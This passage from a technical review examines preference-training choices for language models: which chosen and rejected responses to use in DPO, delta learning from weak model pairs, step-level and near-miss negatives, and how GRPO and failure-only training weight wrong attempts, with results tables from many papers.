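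The approximation holds only while the margins are small and the rejected response is an ordinary sample from the policy. If a reward model picks the worst of five samples, the rejected responses no longer follow the policy's distribution, and the terms don't cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the common on-policy version of best-vs-worst.

The results matched the prediction fairly well. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two methods differed by less than a point on every other benchmark.

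But the same tables show that rejected responses can matter, mostly on benchmarks other than AlpacaEval. Ordinary DPO with the same chosen responses and the worst rejected ones scored slightly lower than the online version on AlpacaEval, at 36.5%, but 2.8 points higher on MMLU, 2.9 on IFEval and 4.2 on TruthfulQA.

Pan and colleagues also replaced part of a fixed dataset with on-policy pairs, which included the model's own responses. When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. When they were poor, the gain was less than two points. They conclude that on-policy data adds to the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones.

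The gain of 4.9 points is larger than the effect of varying the rejected response's quality in the paper's main experiment. If the chosen responses stayed the same, the source of the rejected response mattered more than its quality. The paper is unclear about whether they did. The text describes adding on-policy rejected responses, but the published procedure samples eight responses and keeps the best. If that response outscores the existing chosen one, it becomes the chosen response and the old one becomes the rejected response. Some of the gain may therefore come from better chosen responses.

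### Learning from the difference between weak responses

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve from pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes. If so, SFT on the chosen responses should hurt the model, or at least not help, while preference training on the pairs should make its responses better than the chosen ones. In the simplest case, the bold-heading experiment, training on pairs of answers with three and two headings led a model to write 81 headings.

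A more realistic test used preference pairs from weaker models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, excluding responses from any model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. DPO helped the model slightly, while SFT on the chosen responses hurt it substantially. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct followed the same pattern. Its average over the eight benchmarks was 57.8 before training, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

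Their main experiment tested whether weak pairs could replace the expensive Tülu 3 data. They gave the same prompts to small models and labelled the pairs by model size. The model they trained was about as strong as, or stronger than, every model that wrote the responses.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
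| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o gave their chosen responses a lower average rating (3.98 out of 5 against 4.44). Generating them took about 6% of the compute. The same method also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B, with an average of 55.0 against 54.8.

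Size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, and training with GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

Training on the Qwen pairs lowered the model's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned the safety difference between the two Qwen models, which runs in the wrong direction because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1.

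### A minimum gap and a minimum quality

Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference must be by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 possible combinations. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve.

Training made the model worse when the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. It improved the model when a weaker model wrote the rejected responses instead, so in these runs the rejected response determined whether training helped. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when the rejected responses are much better than the model's own, because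 training then suppresses good behaviour.

The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but once they came from a model about as strong as the one being trained, using a stronger model added little. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, a much weaker model than the one being trained, gave a smaller gain than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict, even when paired with the best available rejected responses. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model.

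Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. A student and two teachers each sort points into two classes, and each is a vector θ that is more accurate the better it aligns with the correct vector θ\*. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction

θ(stronger)/‖θ(stronger)‖ − θ(weaker)/‖θ(weaker)‖.

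This difference always points partly towards θ\*, however poor the two teachers are. It also contains their errors, which can cancel the benefit if they reinforce the student's own. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, such cancellation becomes unlikely as the number of dimensions grows. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

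Assuming that errors are random is optimistic for language models, because they learn from much of the same text. Models from one family may also differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, such as formatting.

### How far both findings can hold

Pan and colleagues' formula actually leads to Geng and colleagues' hypothesis in a simple case. Suppose quality is a single number, and the chosen, rejected and reference responses follow normal distributions with the same width and means μ(c), μ(r) and μ(0). The logarithm of w/l then rises in a straight line with quality, and the formula gives a new policy with mean quality

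μ(0) + [μ(c) − μ(r)]/β.

Only the difference between the chosen and rejected means matters, so the chosen responses can all be worse than the model's own and still improve it, as long as the rejected ones are even worse. Pan and colleagues' remark that nobody should expect a model to far exceed its chosen responses therefore doesn't follow from their formula. The remark fits their special case, in which β = 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, because the trained policy then reproduces the chosen distribution. At β = 0.1, under the same formula, the policy overshoots that distribution.

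This simple case also doesn't explain their experiments, because it makes raising the chosen response's quality exactly as useful as lowering the rejected one's, and it doesn't predict a plateau. A real network has to extrapolate from the responses it sees, and it may do so well for some traits and badly for others. For example, a model can learn to be more careful from two mediocre answers, but it can hardly learn a fact that neither contains.

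Pan and colleagues' theorem about responses outside the data doesn't hold for networks with shared parameters, where it would otherwise rule out such extrapolation. It can fail even if each response has its own parameter. If the chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one loses, the difference must come from responses outside the pair.

The experiments agree more closely than the theories do. In most of Pan and colleagues' runs, the rejected response was already clearly worse than the chosen one, and Geng and colleagues also found little benefit from widening the gap in such cases. The two teams used different scales, so Pan and colleagues' pairs can't be placed exactly on Geng and colleagues' curve. For a developer whose pairs already have a clear gap, both sets of results make further work on the rejected response a low priority.

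The two studies differ more on the chosen response. Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval results kept improving as the chosen responses got better, up to the best available, while Geng and colleagues' averages levelled off. The choice of benchmark explains part of this difference. Across Geng and colleagues' three weak datasets, the AlpacaEval score ranged from 15.8 to 36.1, but the average of 11 benchmarks ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. The benchmark can't explain everything, because the Qwen 3B pairs beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval even though their chosen responses were rated lower.

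### Later tests of the weak-pair recipe

SmolLM3 and *Olmo 3* soon adopted labels based on model size. This is less radical than training on weak pairs, since the larger model in both cases, Qwen3 32B, is strong. *Olmo 3* also reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested truly weak pairs on reasoning. They trained an 8B Nemotron model to prefer math solutions from s1-7B to those from s1-3B, both small reasoning models, without checking any answers. The model did about as well as it did after DPO on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which a program or a judge model had checked for correctness. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions improved it.

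They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Math scores barely changed, but science and code scores improved. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. But the chosen responses also got better, so the result could also support Pan and colleagues' view. Separating the two explanations would take a second series of experiments with the source of the chosen responses fixed.

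Size-based labels are more reliable for search tasks than for reasoning. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked them against known correct answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Among these, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on search tasks and about 66% on reasoning tasks. In one case, training on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered Qwen3 8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points.

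The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which several models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones written by a larger and a smaller model from the same family. The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in points.

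| Model trained | Several models with a judge | Single model pair (average of five pairs) | Nine models without a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Curci and colleagues blame consistent differences in style. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If you pick the answer with bold text as the chosen one, and guess at random when both or neither have it, you will be right 80% of the time. In general, the accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two rates. The policy can widen its margins by learning this cue, and more pairs from the same two models only reinforce it.

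Training on single model pairs produced much wider margins but no better benchmark scores. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. The OLMo pairs lacked this bias and still did badly, so length was not the only problem. On math prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting separated the two models' answers well for one pair and perfectly for another. The researchers did not remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence linking those differences to the poor results is indirect.

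They also did not test Geng and colleagues' best pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. In that pair, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. This may have kept the policy from learning to write longer responses. The judged data also differed from the single pairs in several ways at once, including the quality of the chosen responses.

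Using nine models without a judge is a fairer test of variety, and it helped three of the four models trained, but the results were still well below those from the judged data. It also changed the quality gap, because Curci and colleagues grouped the nine models by benchmark results.

Their detailed results also give a rough test of how much the chosen response matters. When Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected responses, using Qwen3 32B instead of Qwen3 4B to write the chosen ones changed the average by −1.3 to +1.2 points, depending on the model trained. When OLMo 2 1B wrote the rejected responses, moving from the 7B to the 32B OLMo model for the chosen ones raised the average for all five trained models, but by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

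## Which wrong answers should be used when correctness can be checked?

In math and code, a program can often check a response by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running tests. This makes false negatives much rarer, and there are no near-ties, because each response is either right or wrong. Developers still must choose which wrong response to reject, and most draw one at random. In the most direct comparison, rejecting near-misses beat rejecting random wrong answers by 1.6 to 3 points, but the experiment also changed other things. Developers can also change which part of the wrong answer training penalizes.

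### One faulty step

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) shows the weakness of the usual rule with an example. A customer buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets 10% off the total and pays with a $20 bill. How much change is due?

| Step | Chosen response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 2 | Discount: 0.10 × 12 = 1.20 | Discount per notebook: 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 |
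| 3 | 12 − 1.20 = 10.80 | Total discount: 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 |
| 4 | Change: 20 − 10.80 = 9.20 | 12 − 1.20 = 10.80 |
| 5 | | Change: 20 − 12 = 8.00 |

The rejected response goes wrong only in its last step, where it subtracts the price before the discount, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole text. The first step is the same in both responses, so its gradients cancel, but the next three steps are penalized even though they are correct. The policy therefore learns to avoid working out the discount per notebook, which is a good method.

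Some of this penalty on correct steps averages out over many pairs, because correct steps also appear in chosen responses, but the average is noisy with only one or two pairs per problem. A step-level pair avoids the problem by treating the first four steps as part of the prompt and comparing two versions of the fifth, one that subtracts 10.80 and one that subtracts 12, so that the responses differ only in the mistake.

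### Finding the step to blame

A checker that looks only at the final answer can't tell which step was faulty. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found the faulty step by having the model continue from each point in a wrong solution. If 90% of continuations after step 4 reach the right answer and none do after step 5, step 5 is the faulty step. The change in the chance of success, here −0.9, is called the step's advantage.

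In practice, each step was scored by the chance that at least one of five continuations from it succeeds. A step from which 30% of single continuations succeed then scores 83%, so only steps from which the model rarely recovers get a low score. In each of eight wrong solutions per problem, the first step with the lowest score counted as the fault.

Setlur et al. (2024) trained DeepSeek-Math 7B and Llama 2 7B on problems written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ordinary DPO on right and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT, even after they tuned β. Pairing the solutions that differed most in wording helped a little. DPO with step-level negatives did as well as SFT on eight times as many problems, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions did as well as SFT on only twice as many. These comparisons leave out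 the large amount of compute needed to continue every wrong solution from every step.

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitably sampled step-level pairs has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage divided by β. The proof requires the two responses in a pair to share every step before the one being compared. The practical algorithm, as written, instead pairs a complete correct solution with a wrong one cut off after its faulty step. Training then doesn't lower the probability of the text after the mistake, but it still lowers the probability of the correct steps before it. The cut would remove nothing in the notebook example, because the faulty step is the last one.

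The chosen response can also contain faulty steps, since a solution may reach the right answer despite them. When Setlur and colleagues added such steps to correct solutions and fine-tuned a model on the result, it performed worse than before.

### Near-misses picked by a verifier

Lu and colleagues keep whole solutions but pick the wrong ones more carefully. Their verifier, which combines small language models with a symbolic math program, compares each solution with a reference and gives it six error scores. Their weighted sum, called wrongness, is 25% final answer, 20% logical consistency, 15% each for meaning, missing or redundant steps, and symbolic errors, and 10% order of steps. The faulty notebook solution scores 1.0 for its final answer, 0.41 for logic and very little for the rest, so its wrongness is 0.37.

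Filtering reduced about 600,000 solutions by a 7B model to about 10,000 pairs. It removed broken, flawless and hopeless solutions. A solution could serve as a negative only if its wrongness was between 0.3 and 0.7 and it had a clear structural or logical fault. The filtering also targeted solutions that were "hard" in two senses: they had high model confidence, and their wording was close to that of a correct solution.

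Each pair also gets a weight in the loss, based on

wrongness + (1 − confidence) + perplexity/100,

where perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the text. The weights partly work against the selection, which looks for confident mistakes, because the formula favours solutions the model is less sure of. Perplexity typically runs from 5 to 150, so it influences the sum more than wrongness does. The method then divides each weight by the batch average and moves it 70% of the way back to 1. If one pair has three times the raw weight of another and their average equals the batch average, the final weights are 1.15 and 0.85.

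The baseline pairs right and wrong solutions at random and weights all pairs equally, with the same starting checkpoint and training settings. The table shows accuracy in percent for three versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, with standard deviations over five runs for random pairs and three runs for near-misses.

| Starting model | Test | No DPO | Random wrong answers | Near-misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
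| Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.4 |
| Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.3 |
| Instruct after math SFT | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 0.5 |
| Instruct after math SFT | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 ± 0.5 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| Math Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Math Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |

Training with the near-misses gave better results in every comparison, by several standard deviations. Random pairs lowered the MATH score of all three models, including the Instruct model, although the paper's text describes a slight improvement for that model.

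However, no run separated selection from weighting. The weights are so mild that selection probably produced most of the gain. But the verifier also helped select the chosen responses, favoring those with coherent reasoning, whereas the baseline accepted any solution with the right final answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that correct answers with flawed reasoning may explain why random pairs hurt performance on MATH. If so, improvements in the chosen responses could account for much of the gain. Keeping the chosen responses fixed and drawing the wrong ones at random would test this.

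### Testing each function

Developers can find the faulty part of a program by running it. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a 32B model split reference programs into functions and write tests for each one. The model being trained then made eight attempts per problem to fill in the functions. The researchers tested each function by inserting it into the reference program, so that errors elsewhere in the attempt could not affect the result. They kept at most one failing attempt per problem, preferably one with both working and broken functions.

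The training method was a version of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. This version adds a term that raises the probability of working functions and lowers that of broken ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 3B solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 |
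| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| KTO, program labels only | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| KTO, program and function labels | 12.8 | 12.7 |

Over three runs, function labels raised the average by 1.5 points on the first benchmark and 1.4 on the second, but made almost no difference on five easier ones. BigCodeBench Hard has only 148 tasks, so the gain there is about two tasks.

The labels identify the faults. Replacing the functions labeled as broken with reference versions repaired 74.9% of failing programs, compared with 32.9% for functions picked at random and 1.2% for functions that had passed. Labels from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, were much worse because it marked almost half the working functions as broken. Training on its labels cut the BigCodeBench Hard score to about 9.5%, below the score for plain KTO.

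All the KTO and DPO runs drew on the same attempts, so these results don't show whether a partly working program is a better negative than a random failing one. In another test, the researchers ignored function labels that conflicted with the program's result, such as a "broken" label on a function in a program that passed, and the scores fell to 11.5 and 11.9. That run still used the labels that separate working from broken functions in failing programs, so much of the benefit seems to come from catching faults that the program's own tests missed.

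### Breaking the rule of a puzzle

In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) construct wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. One method alters the correct output, for example by shifting it or adding noise. Another reverses part of the program that generates the puzzle, and a third uses GPT-5.4 to rewrite the rule as something close to its opposite.

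DPO on these pairs improved on SFT by an average of 2.48 points over three models and six benchmarks. This average somewhat overstates the gain because it uses the best-scoring kind of negative for each model and benchmark. The four ways of altering the output each gave an average gain of between 1.66 and 2.04 points. Nearly half of the 2.48-point gain comes from one benchmark, ARCcommunity, whose scores move in steps of 2.17 points, which implies it has only 46 puzzles. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 1.7 points.

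Wrong answers made by carefully breaking a puzzle's rules did not clearly beat those made by crudely altering the output. On ARC-AGI-1, the original 400-puzzle benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B started at 59.4% and scored 60.3% with reversed programs, between 59.1% and 60.1% with edited rules, and 61.5% with random noise and swapped boundary cells. Minitron 8B did best with reversed programs, at 72.4%, but the best kind of altered output was only two puzzles behind.

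Chen and colleagues' chat models collapsed when every rejected response was a copy of the chosen one with two tokens switched. Such copies may work better in puzzles because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test the models' own wrong answers as rejected responses, so it is unclear whether constructing wrong answers was worth the effort.

### Using every failed attempt

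Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly avoids choosing among wrong answers by using all of them. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method for training reasoning models, the model attempts each problem several times, often 8 or 16. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt's weight in the update, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

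If k of G attempts are right, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for one problem, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, is

σ · (s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right attempts and s₋ is the average over the wrong ones. GRPO therefore compares the average success with the average failure. With eight attempts, the weights are as follows.

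| Right attempts | σ | Weight of each right attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | |

A single wrong answer to an easy problem counts seven times as much as each of seven wrong answers to a hard one. Wrong answers to the same problem count equally, no matter how close they are to being correct.

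GRPO has the same problem as in the notebook example. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it can't identify the tokens responsible for a failure. Averaging over the group helps, though, because if two of four right attempts and two of four wrong ones work out the discount per notebook, the increases and decreases in that step's probability roughly cancel.

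### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no reward signal. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

The chance that eight attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong is under 1% when the success rate p is 0.5, but 66% when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% for the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a dataset with measured success rates. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share of such groups reached 85% at the worst point of training. These groups can still change the policy if the loss includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty dominated the update on problems where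 all 512 attempts succeeded or all failed.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. If 44% of groups are discarded, it has to sample about 179 to get 100 useful ones. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes DAPO for generating every attempt before discarding any, and instead predicts each problem's difficulty first. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives harder problems more attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give takes 11 attempts at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05.

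Missing training signals don't fully explain why some problems are hard to learn. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), problems that the model was slow to learn contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of 156 slow problems contributed to at least as many updates as the average learnable problem (3.13).

Other methods extract a signal from the failures themselves. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) penalizes each wrong attempt according to the policy's confidence in it. If q is the attempt's average probability per token (a geometric mean) and n its length, the reward is

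−(1/n) · q/(γ − q),

where γ is a constant to tune. With γ = 1, an attempt with q = 0.9 gets nine times the penalty of an equally long one with q = 0.5. This puts the most pressure on mistakes the policy favours, as MC-PO does by choosing which response to reject. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another remedy, RL-ZVP, which derives nonzero advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

### Training on failures alone

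In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts of this kind of training separately. One model learned only from its right attempts and another only from its wrong ones, with eight attempts at each of 7,500 MATH problems. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math 7B's pass@k, the percentage of problems it answers correctly at least once in k attempts. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems.

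| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Failures, with successes at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone gave nearly the full gain at one attempt without the decline at 256 attempts. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to only a few problems, but the decline from training on successes also appears on MATH.

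The explanation is the same softmax arithmetic that causes squeezing, but here it helps the policy. Because the policy has just written the wrong answer, the answer's tokens tend to be likely ones, and the probability they lose spreads over plausible alternatives. Once the policy stops making a mistake, the mistake disappears from the training data. Training on correct answers instead concentrates probability on the solutions the policy has already found. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that correct answers sharpen existing patterns and wrong ones promote exploration, but concludes that training needs both.

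Failures are especially useful when the checker can't confirm success. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems with only a few public tests in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Every program that failed these tests was wrong, but among Qwen3 4B's programs that passed, 21% were also wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 65% on TACO. Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of failed attempts and never directly raises the probability of passing ones. It multiplies the penalty by the share of passing attempts in each group of attempts at a problem, so it ignores groups in which every attempt failed.

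| Training | CodeContests, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO does far better than GRPO with many attempts, but GRPO leads by ten points with one attempt, even though it rewarded some wrong programs. Zhu and colleagues' failure-only model did about as well as GRPO with one attempt, so the harm from leaving out successes seems to depend on the model, the task and the method.

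### What pairwise training can borrow

The GRPO formula gives a reason beyond convenience to use random wrong answers. At the first step of DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the policy generated the attempts, pairing a random success with a random failure gives an average update of (β/2) · (s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong attempts. This update has the same direction as GRPO's. A random wrong answer is therefore a noisy but unbiased sample of the policy's errors on that problem. Choosing near misses deliberately departs from that average, so it requires evidence that training on some failures is more useful than training on others.

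Training on every success–failure pair removes the noise from drawing pairs at random but changes how much each problem counts. A problem with four right attempts out of eight yields 16 pairs, and one with a single right attempt yields seven. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, gives problems the same relative weights. Developers who want harder problems to count equally can limit the number of pairs per problem.

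DPO automatically drops groups that are all right or all wrong, because they yield no pairs, so it loses the same hard problems. Extra attempts help here too. At a success rate of p = 0.05, eight attempts produce at least one usable pair 34% of the time, and 32 attempts produce one 81% of the time.

Training on failures alone transfers less well to DPO, which needs a chosen response and usually takes its failures from a fixed dataset. As the policy changes, these failures become improbable, and lowering their probability further risks squeezing. Generating new pairs during training would reduce this risk but require more sampling.

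It is also unknown whether near-misses help a model that gets many attempts. Lu and colleagues and Nechnech and colleagues tested only one answer per problem, generated by always taking the most probable next token. On CodeContests, GRPO looked best by that kind of measure but fell below the untrained model at 512 attempts.
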